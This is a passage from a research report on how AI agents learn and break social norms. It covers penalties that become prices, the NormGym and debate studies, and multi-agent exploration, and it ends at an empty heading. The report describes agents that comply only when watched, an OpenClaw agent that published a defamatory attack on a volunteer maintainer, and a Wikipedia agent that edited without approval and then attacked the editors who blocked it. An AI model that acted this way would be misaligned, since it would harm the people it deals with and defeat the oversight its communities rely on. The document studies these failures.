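The experiments show that peer reports can identify violators even when many reporters lie. The results are less encouraging for an agent that is still learning the norms. The researchers counted an agent as a violator if it broke any norm during a run, so a newcomer that made one honest mistake would be a correct target for removal. The penalty is also the same whether the violation hurt one person or a thousand. Only the competing agents could file reports, so a reader misled by a false advertisement depended on one of the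 advertiser's rivals to object.

### Whether a penalty becomes a price

All these methods attach a cost to harm, and an agent may decide that the cost is worth paying. People sometimes do. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by four in the afternoon. For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centres, chosen at random, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, worth a little under $3, for arriving at least ten minutes late. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, and the study ended after week 20. Averaging the figures for individual centres gives these results:

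| Period | Late arrivals per week, centres with the fine | Late arrivals per week, other centres |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, with the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

The fine doubled the number of late arrivals, and removing it didn't bring the number down again. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations, but their data don't show which is right. Parents may have worried before that repeated lateness would have some serious but unstated consequence, and then learned that the worst was a small fine. Or they may have seen the teacher's staying late as a favour they shouldn't abuse, until the fine made it a service they could buy. The money went to the centre's owner, not to the teacher who stayed late.

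The effect isn't universal. Gneezy and Rustichini found it again in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), but they had always accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. In *Is a fine still a price?* (2020), Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues asked people in an online survey how they would behave in a similar situation. Fines made them less likely to say they would be late, but parents may not do what they say in a survey.

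*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that after the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late from its after-school centres, late collections fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had first consulted parents and explained how lateness affected staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases. Because the town did all of this together, nobody can say which part mattered most.

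Unlike these parents, a Q-learning robot has no sense of obligation for a fine to weaken. From the start, it responds only to rewards and penalties. A language model may be more like the parents, since it has learned from human text that pushing in is wrong before anyone attaches points to it. The shop that operates the robot could also react as the parents did, and budget for complaints if each one costs it a small fixed sum.

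Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, argue that the problem is built into training by scores. A norm forbids X, but the agent learns that X is penalised if somebody notices. A single trained policy records how strongly each consideration counts but, according to Baum and colleagues, not that one consideration overrides another, or why. For example, the supermarket robot got 10 points for pushing in and 9 for waiting, and lost 20 if someone objected, so it will push in whenever it estimates the chance of an objection to be below 5%.

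Their argument also implies that testing can't prove an agent will behave well when unobserved. Training can score only observed behaviour, so an agent that always obeys can earn the same scores as one that obeys only when it might be observed. Baum and colleagues leave open which of these agents training tends to produce. The objection has less force against learners that keep norms separate from rewards, such as Neufeld's.

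### Norms that people weigh

Many norms are supposed to give way when something more important is at stake. Customers keep their distance, but they will squeeze past someone to reach a man who has collapsed. A robot that treated keeping its distance as absolute would be no help to him. Customers also queue, but may let a parent with a screaming baby go first. Learning norms like these includes learning to weigh them against other concerns, and even Baum and colleagues accept that some norms need interpretation case by case.

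It then matters whether the robot weighs the right things. The man's need for help is a good reason to come close to people, but their being too polite to complain is not. A charge based on estimated harm, as in *Be Considerate*, stays the same whether or not anybody notices the harm, while a charge based on complaints or reports disappears when nobody notices. Even with a good estimate of harm, the robot should not be allowed to take every action in exchange for a charge. When nobody can undo a violation, removing the option is safer than charging for it.

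Paying bystanders doesn't mean they consented, either. In the version of the test that left everyone 1 point better off, each bystander received 3 points for a loss of 2 but had no chance to refuse. The shop could offer the payment beforehand and test only on customers who accept. If a customer turned down 3 points, the robot would also learn that she expected to lose more than that, before it had come near her. But the shop couldn't make the offer to the wheelchair user who finds the ramp blocked an hour later.

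## How language-model agents learn unfamiliar norms

A language model's training text describes queuing, so the model should break fewer common norms than the Q-learning robot did. The model still has to learn the customs of a particular shop from what people do and what they object to.

Testing whether a model can learn an unfamiliar norm is hard, because a model that behaves well may only be recalling a norm from its training text. Two research groups avoided this problem in autumn 2026 by inventing norms, much as Köster and colleagues did with their taboo on a harmless berry. Their results seem to conflict. One group found that models learn too little from watching others, and the other found that models copy far too much.

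### Fifty invented norms

Li and colleagues released NormGym in November 2026. It is a small grid world laid out as a café, a bank, a library or one of seven other public places. A newcomer has to reach a target, such as a seat or the counter, and then leave. Between five and nine other agents, controlled by scripts, have similar errands. The community has one norm, and nobody tells the newcomer what it is. The 50 norms fall into four families:

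- *Access* norms (12) limit where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave by the left door.
- *Procedure* norms (11) govern how or when an agent may move, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- *Coordination* norms (16) set the shape of the queue at the counter, such as one step to the left and then straight back.
- *Allocation* norms (11) govern how agents share doors, seats and space. Under one of them, agents in orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom door and blue by the right.

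The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red cross appears beside it for one step. At least one scripted agent ignores the norm so that the newcomer can observe sanctions. The newcomer earns 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 20 for each violation. At every step, the model receives a picture of the room and some text, chooses a move, and writes down its current guess at the norm.

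After that the agent can no longer revise its guess. It faces three new episodes in the café and three in a place it hasn't seen. The researchers arrange these tests so that the shortest route breaks the norm, which makes it hard to comply by luck. To succeed, the agent must reach both goals without a violation. The table gives the percentage of successful tests. All columns except the last are for the café.

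| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms | All norms, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, simpler network | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, network for spatial patterns | 44.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 12.7 | 2.0 |
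| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human on each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

Most of the difficulty is in learning the norm. In the café, GPT-5.6 Sol fell 56 points short of a perfect score when it had to work out the norm itself, and telling it the norm reduced that shortfall by about 47 points. Most of what the models learned carried over to new places.

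The human score in the table overstates how well a typical person would do, because it uses only the best person's result on each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people attempted each one. Li and colleagues used the best result because they wanted to show that people could solve the tasks.

The deep reinforcement learning agents were neural-network versions of the Q-learning robot. They trained for a million steps on each norm, 5,000 times as many as the language models. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the simpler network reached both goals in every café test but rarely complied, so it succeeded in only 6.7% of tests. With penalties, its score for reaching goals fell from 100% to 10.7%, and its success rate rose only to 8.0%. It spent more than half of its steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the tests it only waited. The heavy penalty seems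 to have discouraged it from moving, as expected from the earlier example with a penalty of 2,000.

### Learning from their own violations

Li and colleagues had a language model score every guess against the true norm. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although violations continued. Guesses improved most after an agent's own violations, less after someone else's, and hardly at all after it watched others comply.

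In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without getting a red cross. The model kept its guess until step 96, when it was sanctioned for one of its own moves.

Every violation in NormGym draws a sanction, so a single unpunished move was enough to refute the guess. The evidence would have been overwhelming even in a shop where customers object to only one violation in four. If the 173 moves had been violations, and each had an independent 75% chance of going unpunished, the chance that all of them would do so is

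$$0.75^{173} \approx 2 \times 10^{-22}$$

A learner like Oldenburg and Tan's, which updates the probability of each candidate rule after every action it observes, would have dropped this rule after a few moves.

The way NormGym presents the evidence may explain part of this gap. When the newcomer breaks the norm, the prompt describes the violation in words. The newcomer's memory holds its last ten steps and up to five older ones in which it broke the norm. Another agent's violation appears only as a red cross in the picture. A model that reads text better than pictures would learn less from others this way, whatever its social abilities. However, people used the same interface, and most reported learning at least as much from watching as from their own mistakes. An obvious next experiment is to describe everyone's sanctions in words.

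### The cost to everyone else in the café

Breaking one of these arbitrary norms doesn't directly harm other agents, but a clumsy newcomer still gets in their way. If it moves onto an occupied square, it pushes the other agent off. The newcomer loses 5 points, but the agent it pushed is not compensated for the detour. Weaker models collided more often than the strongest ones, and they also lengthened other agents' journeys and lowered those agents' average reward. The deep reinforcement learning agents collided with another agent in about 64% of café tests.

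Collisions don't affect the success rate, because NormGym counts them separately from norm violations. A newcomer that pushes three customers aside on its way to the correct door still passes. A designer who chose a model for a real café by its success rate alone could overlook how much it bothers the customers.

### Training on practice questions

Li and colleagues also tried to teach the skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, always within the same family. In one exercise, the model saw a record of past behaviour and sanctions and had to judge whether another agent's next move would break the norm. In another, it had to choose a permitted move.

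The model got much better at the exercises, with its accuracy at judging moves rising from 53.4%, close to guessing, to 79.9%. But this hardly helped when it had to learn a norm from experience in the café. The untrained model never succeeded, and the best training, which combined the two exercises, raised its success rate to 13.7%, or 7 tests out of 51. Training on judgement alone left the rate at zero. Even after training, the model's guesses hardly changed when it watched others. Practice at reading a prepared record evidently doesn't make a small model good at learning by observation, though a larger model might gain more from the same training.

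### Silence as a sanction

*Reading the Room* (Wynn et al., October 2026) studies norms of conversation. Three language-model agents debate hard exam questions. Two know the group's norm, and the third is a newcomer. The researchers wrote 48 norms, such as requiring every message to contain a musical note, to have exactly three paragraphs, or to replace "and" with the invented word "drendal".

If the newcomer's last message complied, the other agents share their reasoning, which helps it answer the question. Otherwise, each of them replies only "No response." Silence counted as approval in Vinitsky and colleagues' model, so an agent that moved from one community to the other would interpret silence the wrong way round. A newcomer that violates a norm here loses some help, while the others continue debating. It mostly watches during the early questions and participates more over the series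 of 50.

A newcomer that simply remembered the last ten debates stayed below 30% accuracy on the exam questions and rarely followed the norm, even when it was a frontier model, Claude Sonnet. This may be partly because the instructions never mention a norm. They only encourage the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others won't engage. NormGym's prompt, by contrast, instructs the model to infer the group's norm. Newcomers to real communities often aren't told to look for norms, so the debate may be more realistic in this respect.

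Wynn and colleagues then added a *normative module*, a separate component that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They tried four designs:

- *Direct edit* gives a language model some past conversations and asks it to make the draft consistent with them.
- *Infer and edit* first writes a statement of the norm in one or two sentences, and then edits the draft to satisfy it.
- *Contrastive* compares the other agents' messages with newcomer messages that drew a refusal, and looks for a rule that explains the difference.
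- *Theory of mind* estimates what each of the other agents believes the norm to be, and uses this to revise its own hypothesis after every debate.

The modules raised compliance well above what memory alone achieved, but results varied widely with the module's design and the model inside it. Direct edit, the simplest design, did best, with average compliance of 61%. Averaged over the designs, compliance was 69% with Gemma 4 31B, 36% with Qwen3 8B and 35% with GPT-5 nano. The infer-and-edit design reached 63% with Gemma but only 6% with Qwen and 12% with GPT-5 nano, probably because a wrong statement of the norm spoils every edit that follows.

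Adding a symbol or a fixed phrase was the easiest kind of norm, at 61%. Using a word at least a certain number of times was harder, at 42%, and using it an exact number of times was hardest, at 17%. Results differed even between nearly identical norms. Qwen3 8B with direct edit complied 62% of the time when messages had to begin with the invented word "gramblix", but less than 2% of the time when the word was "zorbax". A model that had learned the rule "begin with this word" should have complied with both. Some failures may also come from the set-up, because the contrastive module's editing instructions specify plain text without special characters, which conflicts with any norm that requires a symbol.

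### Copying habits along with norms

Wynn and colleagues next gave each of the two experienced agents its own habits. One might write entirely in lower case, while the other might use many exclamation marks. No agent refused to talk to a newcomer for leaving these habits out. Copying them anyway, along with the norm, is called *over-imitation*.

Modules that followed the true norm better also copied more habits, and many modules copied habits more often than they followed the norm. The contrastive and theory-of-mind designs, which take sanctions into account, copied habits somewhat less. But when the norm was to include a lightning-bolt symbol, the theory-of-mind module wrote a rule that also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". It assigned purposes to the symbols, using bolts to mark paragraphs and stars to mark secondary points in lists.

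The newcomer could have distinguished the compulsory norms from the optional habits. If one experienced agent uses a star, the other doesn't, and they keep talking to each other, then the star can't be compulsory. The theory-of-mind module was even instructed to look for features present in every response from the experienced agents. Copying the habits was more reasonable for direct edit, which was instructed to be consistent with past conversations.

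A supermarket robot with the same weakness might copy the woman in front of it and learn both to queue and to squeeze every loaf on the shelf. Other customers would have to buy the squashed bread.

Children over-imitate too, often because they assume an adult's odd action is the proper way to do things. But preschoolers copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a drawback for them. To see whether models would do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the experienced agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. They told both the newcomer and the module about the limit.

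Accuracy and compliance both fell steeply for nearly every combination of module and model, whereas a selective learner would have skipped the sonnet and kept the norm. Both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the earlier tests. The researchers conclude that the modules went on copying, because the drops were largest where copying had been most common. The evidence is indirect, but the conclusion is plausible because a sonnet alone takes up roughly half of the limit, which leaves little room for the reasoning, the answer and the norm.

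### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Differences between the tasks explain much of this. In the debate, a model can directly reuse the text of other agents' messages, and before the word limit, adding an extra star had no downside for it. In NormGym, the other agents have their own goals, so a newcomer that copied their moves would end up in the wrong place. It first has to infer a rule from what it sees.

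The two studies also had no models in common. The newcomer in the debates was the small Gemma 3 4B, and most of the modules ran on fairly small models too. In NormGym, the small open models succeeded in at most 4% of tests, so its findings about norm learning come mainly from three much stronger models.

Strong models also infer rules that don't exist. In NormGym, Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5's final guesses often listed four or more rules. Of these, 43% had no basis in the norm or the instructions, and another 29% repeated the instructions. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a compulsory exit route and several areas to avoid. The model still had the highest success rate, because obeying an imaginary rule lowers the score only if it stops the agent from finishing. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer had a similar problem.

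Li and colleagues also ran a test closer to Wynn and colleagues'. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored perfectly on six of the eight, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. In one of the two failures, it took the pauses for a system of queueing and giving way and missed the real norm, which was about a door. GPT-5.6 Sol was much more selective than the models in the debates, though the test was fairly easy because it used only norms the model had already mastered.

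Both sets of failures could come from models making poor use of the *absence* of a sanction. The 173 unpunished moves should have led GPT-5.6 Sol to reject its guess, and an agent that got replies without the star should have concluded that the star wasn't required. An agent that overlooks such evidence will hold on to false rules, whether it guessed or copied them. Neither study tested this explanation directly. A component like Vinitsky and colleagues' classifiers, which learn from both punished and unpunished moments, might help.

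Stronger models have appeared since. They may be better at learning norms, but neither study included them.

### An agent that attacked a volunteer

Agents with access to the internet already take part in human communities, and two of them broke local norms in early 2026. These incidents made the news because they were unusual, so they can't show how often agents misbehave. Unlike in the experiments, both communities had already stated the relevant rule.

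In February, an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for operating language models as autonomous agents. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, on the rule that the agent broke. Coding agents had been flooding open-source projects with poor contributions, so matplotlib required that any new code involve a person who could show that they understood it.

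The task the agent chose also had the label "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project reserves such tasks for beginners to learn on. He had spent longer writing this one up than he would have needed to make the change himself.

When Shambaugh closed the request, the agent answered with a link to a blog post that attacked him by name. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*, the post accused him of discrimination and hypocrisy. The agent later apologised, but the post had already done some damage. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him, and had to take the article down.

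The agent responded to Shambaugh's refusal by attacking him, but it had dealt with other feedback more constructively. In *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on its blog, it describes how it ran a script to replace 52 uses of a function, failed an automated check almost immediately, and traced the failure to the way the function handles different kinds of data.

Shambaugh reports that the agent's operator, who came forward anonymously, described the project as a social experiment. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* adds that the aim was to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The operator apologised and denied that he had ordered the post or read it before publication, but The Decoder reports nothing else from him that would settle who wrote what. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh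 thought that a person might have prompted the attack, or that it might have grown out of the agent's personality file, which the agent could edit. OpenClaw's default version of that file tells agents to "be resourceful before asking", which is poor advice for an agent new to a community.

### An agent that complained about its block

In March, Wikipedia's editors dealt with an agent called TomWikiAssist, which had started editing without the approval Wikipedia requires for automated accounts. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes the agent's list of articles it wrote, including one on Constitutional AI, a method for training language models. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* reports that the agent's owner told it to edit Wikipedia, but it chose the articles itself and published its changes without human approval.

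The agent had been editing for weeks before anyone flagged it, and it later complained that it hadn't been rejected sooner. The editors had been silent because they hadn't noticed the unapproved bot, which shows the danger of treating silence as approval.

Editors blocked the account and asked who was behind it, and one of them used a "kill switch" meant to stop agents that run on Claude. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent then accused the editors of breaking Wikipedia's policies on harassment and personal attacks. Because the block prevented it from filing a formal complaint, it asked other editors to consider filing one. It then lost the right to edit even its own discussion page. On its blog, it called the block fair but the investigation hostile.

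The agent could cite Wikipedia's policies in its defence, but it had never applied for approval. Knowing a community's written norms evidently doesn't ensure that an agent will follow them. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reports that the agent described a "motivated reasoning failure mode" in how it had handled the policies.

Volunteers had to find the account, question it and deal with its complaints. In late March, editors voted 40–2 to ban the use of language models to write or rewrite articles. Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* reports that the previous guideline had prohibited only generating new articles from scratch. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the change, said it addressed growing problems with both people and agents, so TomWikiAssist was at most one cause among several. The new rule also restricts people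 who had been using language models carefully, although they may still use one to suggest improvements to their own writing.

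## How much exploration a group needs and can bear

Matplotlib's volunteers and Wikipedia's editors each had to deal with a single agent. In a community with dozens of learners, somebody may be exploring nearly all the time, even if each learner does so rarely. If each of $n$ agents explores independently with probability $\varepsilon$ on a given step, the chance that at least one of them explores is

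$$\psi = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat use *global exploration* to mean the probability that at least one agent explores on a given step. If each agent explores with probability $\varepsilon = 0.05$, global exploration is 40% for 10 agents and 92% for 50. To reduce it to 5% in a group of 50, each agent would have to explore on only about one step in 1,000.

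Most exploratory actions break no norm. But if one action in five is forbidden, 50 supermarket robots exploring at this rate would together commit at least one violation on 39% of steps.

### How one agent's exploration misleads the others

Agents that learn side by side also learn from each other's experiments, often wrongly. A small game that researchers use to study this has two agents choose between A, B and C at the same moment. Both receive the same number of points:

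| | Second agent picks A | Second agent picks B | Second agent picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent picks A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent picks B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First agent picks C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose both agents have learned to pick A, and the second agent tries B once. The first agent receives −30. With a learning rate of 0.5, its entry for A falls from 11 to −9.5, so it switches to C, which it values at about zero. The second agent returns to A, but A now earns it nothing, so it starts to move away from A too. Matignon and colleagues call this the *alter-exploration problem*, in which an agent reacts to a one-off experiment as if the other agent had changed its policy. At a learning rate of 0.1, the entry would have fallen only to 6.9, and the first agent would have stayed with A.

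Agents that begin by choosing at random may never learn to choose A. Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019) explain in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that A looks terrible at this stage because the other agent so often picks B, so both agents move towards C. From there they can move up to B and 7 points, but not to A, because whoever tries A first loses 30.

One remedy is to learn more slowly from bad results than from good ones, because a bad result may be caused by somebody else's experiment. This is risky for an agent that is also learning norms, since a sanction is also a bad result. The robot that pushed in three times without complaint valued pushing in at 8.75, and one objection cut that to about −0.6. If it learned from bad results at a rate of 0.05, the objection would cut the value only to 7.8, and the robot would keep pushing in.

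Palmer and colleagues found that agents learn better joint policies when they can see each other. In their simulation, two firefighters each made an irrevocable choice about how to fight a fire. Existing learning methods mostly settled on good joint policies when the firefighters could watch each other choose, and did much worse when they could not.

Agents can also coordinate the timing of their exploration, by all exploring at once or by taking turns. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that some tasks need exploration planned for the whole group. But the usual methods don't do this. *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that even sophisticated methods that reward novelty were designed for a single learner.

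### What observers conclude from violations

A newcomer that learns norms by watching others may take the explorers' violations as evidence that there is no norm. Some learners are easier to mislead than others, and a single exploratory queue-jump is enough to mislead Scheutz and Little's robot permanently.

Oldenburg and Tan's learner is much harder to mislead. In the earlier example, a customer has an 88% chance of waiting if there is a norm against pushing in and a 27% chance if there isn't. The learner's belief in the norm therefore keeps rising unless about 40% or more of the people and robots it watches push in. If customers push in one time in 20 and untrained robots do so at random half the time, the robots would have to make up about three-quarters of the queue to stop the learner from picking up the norm. That is unlikely in a supermarket, but it could happen in an online community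 where most of the newcomers are agents.

A learner's own doubts also lead it to break norms in front of others. Instead of using a threshold, Oldenburg and Tan's agents can sample: they draw a set of norms at random, according to the norms' probabilities, and follow that set for a while. A sampling robot that is 86% sure of the queuing norm pushes in about one time in seven. Oldenburg and Tan suggest sampling for exploration and thresholds for cases where a violation would be seriously harmful.

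### Too much exploration and too little

A group that never explored would avoid all these problems, but it could get stuck with bad behaviour. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied a population of selfish Q-learners playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents that cooperate get 3 points each, and two that defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 4 and its partner gets nothing.

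In every round, each agent first picks a partner, who cannot refuse. The agent can see only what every other agent did last time. Agents get points only from the game, so they have to learn which partners are worth picking. They explore on 5% of moves in the game and 10% of partner choices.

When the researchers paired agents at random, all of them learned to defect. When agents could choose, the population went through four phases:

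1. At first almost everyone defected, because agents hadn't learned to choose partners and cooperating earned them nothing.
2. From about 2,500 episodes, agents learned to pick partners who had cooperated, and exploited them.
3. From about 5,000 episodes, agents learned to retaliate. Exploitation fell, and by 10,000 episodes mutual cooperation was more common.
4. After about 15,000 episodes, most agents played tit-for-tat, copying their partner's last move, and most encounters were cooperative.

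Anastassacos and colleagues then changed the exploration rate. With more exploration, the population moved through the phases faster but ended up cooperating less. With too little, it never reached cooperation, even with twice as many episodes.

The payoffs help explain why trying a different move can be useful early and harmful later. An agent that tries cooperating among defectors gives others a partner worth choosing. Once the others cooperate, though, an agent that tries defecting gains 1 point while its partner loses 3. The damage can also spread, with one random defection setting off several deliberate ones. A tit-for-tat player that meets the explorer next will defect in return, and since others see only its last move, it then looks like a defector too.

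This suggests exploring a lot at first and less once a good norm has taken hold, but agents can't easily tell when one has. Anastassacos and colleagues argue that agents need to keep exploring because the others keep changing. Their results don't establish an ideal exploration rate for any other setting. Their agents formed a cooperative society only after thousands of episodes in which they exploited whoever was kind to them, and people in a supermarket would not put up with that.

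### Limiting the harm a team does

Later work tries to keep exploration useful while limiting the harm. In *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) gave the whole team one limit on unsafe events such as collisions. If a team of eight may have 40 collisions, separate limits would allow each agent five, but a shared limit lets an agent with a harder job have more.

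Second, they rewarded agents for seeing unfamiliar things rather than for acting unpredictably. In the simplest version, an observation earns a bonus of 1 the first time an agent sees it, 1/2 the second time and 1/3 the third. An agent can collect this bonus by going somewhere new, without making random moves that might hit somebody.

In simulations with six to ten rovers that had to inspect sites together, teams trained this way did about as well as teams with no safety limit and had about half the collision costs. The shared limit worked better than separate ones as the number of rovers grew. The method still relies on penalties, so it reduces collisions but doesn't eliminate them. A shared limit also doesn't account for who gets hit, so forty collisions with forty shoppers count the same as forty with one man who can't get out of the way.

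### When caution does harm

Aydeniz and colleagues also trained agents with the safety limit but without the bonus for new observations. In two of the tasks, these agents learned early to stand still, so they had few collisions but failed at the tasks.

A robot that treats every action it hasn't observed as forbidden can likewise fail to help a customer who has collapsed, and a count of violations won't include the harm to him.

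Much therefore depends on whether an agent assumes that actions nobody has mentioned are allowed (*default permission*) or forbidden (*default prohibition*). Philosophers call these principles natural liberty and residual prohibition.

*Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017) found in a series of experiments that people use both default permission and default prohibition, depending on whether they learned the rules as permissions or as prohibitions. People who learned a mixture of the two leaned towards default permission.

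Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, tested the pattern again with 80 adults and a story about mice on a farm with four barns. Half read that mice may visit the red and yellow barns, and the other half read that mice must not visit them. Everyone rated whether a mouse may visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average rating was 1.9 after the permissions and 5.7 after the prohibitions.

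These opposite answers make sense if the rules come from a helpful teacher who knows them all. Such a teacher would list whichever is shorter, the forbidden barns or the permitted ones. One of Gaus and Nichols's participants reasoned that if the green barn were off limits, there would be a rule about it. But according to *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), children who learned prohibitions were still restrictive about what else was allowed until age five.

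A robot rarely has such a teacher. If it took Scheutz and Little's list of norms as complete, it would conclude that it may push in. Customers don't demonstrate everything that is allowed either, because they are in the shop to buy food. Two robots in the same shop could end up with opposite defaults just because one team of engineers wrote a list of prohibitions and the other recorded demonstrations.

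Gaus and Nichols argue that default permission is better for a society as a whole because it lets people explore the new circumstances that keep arising in an open society. *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty* objects that Gaus's defence of that presumption rests on a thought experiment that shows only the trivial point that there is a presumption in favour of liberty when liberty is the only concern, as there would be for any other concern considered alone.

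Even if Gaus and Nichols are right about people, their argument applies only partly to robots. A person who tries something new usually has to live among those who object to it, while a robot's maker may be far away from them.

The default can vary by action. People are less willing to assume that an unmentioned action is allowed if it could hurt somebody, and a robot could work the same way. It would be free to turn back in an empty aisle, but would need evidence that squeezing past an old man is allowed before doing it. The robot would have to estimate harm, but wouldn't need a complete list of norms.

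### Norms that deserve to be broken

So far, this report has treated violations as mistakes or harms. But suppose the regulars in a shop expect teenagers to let every adult go first, and glare at teenagers who don't. A robot that learned this norm perfectly would help to enforce it.

People often change such norms by breaking them. In 1960, four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in a Greensboro store and asked for service. Others joined them, and the store began serving Black customers at the counter that summer. The students chose which rule to break, broke it openly, and took the consequences themselves. An epsilon-greedy robot explores at random, so it is as likely to break a good norm as a bad one. It also doesn't do so openly, and it suffers no consequences itself.

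There is a strong case for leaving this kind of norm-breaking to people. Those who live under a norm know more than an agent does about its effects on them, and they have to live with whatever replaces it. One shopper who ignores a custom has little effect on it, but a company with 50 identical robots in a shop could wear the custom away without any customer deciding that it should go. Agents can also be wrong about who is in the right. In a blog post, the agent MJ Rathbun accused a volunteer of discrimination for enforcing a rule that protected beginners.

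However, a fleet that obeys a bad norm also reinforces it, because each robot that makes a teenager wait gives newcomers more evidence that teenagers are supposed to wait. The robots' maker will influence the norm either way, but it could at least choose the direction openly, for instance by telling the shop that its robots will serve people in order of arrival.

The case for letting an agent break a norm on its own is strongest in an emergency, when following an otherwise good norm would hurt somebody and there's no time to ask. The agent then breaks the norm to prevent that harm, not to learn anything, so this isn't exploration.

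### PAVE, a system for justified violations

Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, built a system that lets language-model agents break traffic rules in emergencies. Its name stands for its four modules:

- *Perception* lists what matters in the scene: whether an officer is present and how far away, what other people are doing, and any hazards, with their distance and severity.
- *Assessment* gives five scores from 1 to 100. Four are for the risk of getting caught, how many others are complying, how strongly people think one ought to comply, and the benefit of breaking the rule. The fifth is *legitimacy*, which depends on whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible, and whether any lawful action would do as well.
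- *Verdict* decides. If legitimacy is below the agent's threshold, the agent must comply, however large the benefit.
- *Emulation* carries out the decision and keeps the violation to the one rule that stands in the way.

In one example, crossing on red has a legitimacy score of 78 during a fire and 18 at the same crossing the next day, when there is no fire.

The researchers tested this in a simulated town. Eight agents were in a café when a fire broke out, and the way out led across a junction with a red light. In a second scenario, traffic officers at some of the junctions told people to hold back. In a third, there was no fire, but scripted pedestrians jaywalked in front of agents who were 15 minutes late for a meeting. The table gives results with GPT-4o, as a share of the times agents had to decide. The ordinary agents used the same language model without PAVE's modules.

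| | PAVE | PAVE without the legitimacy threshold | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the traffic rule to escape the fire | 81% | not reported | 12% |
| Broke unrelated rules during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Obeyed officers | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Copied the jaywalkers | 4% | 39% | 58% |

The ordinary agents were too obedient in some cases and too lax in others. Some queued at the red light while the café burned, yet more than half of those who were late copied a jaywalker. Yehia and colleagues traced the excessive obedience to the agents' importance ratings, which are higher for socially unusual events such as a break-up. As a result, a fire scored about the same as a red light.

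With PAVE, agents went back to obeying the lights about four steps after they escaped the fire. Removing the legitimacy threshold made agents copy jaywalkers nearly ten times as often.

Some of the design choices are questionable, though. The researchers count obeying an officer as a success even when the agent itself judges that it should leave. That is sensible if the officer can see more than the agent, but authorities can be wrong, as when a remote assistant told a Waymo car that there was no active school bus. Each agent's threshold for breaking rules comes from its personality, so a character described as a risk-taker breaks them more readily. That makes the characters realistic, but a supermarket robot's threshold should depend on who could get hurt. The measures also count violations rather than harm to other people, such as forcing a driver to swerve.

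The tests are also easy in one respect, because it was obvious that the fire was an emergency and that being late was not. Yehia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test disputed emergencies or conflicting authorities. They wrote the rules by hand, so the agents never had to work out whether a rule existed. The language models date from 2024, and newer ones might need less help.

### A decision rule

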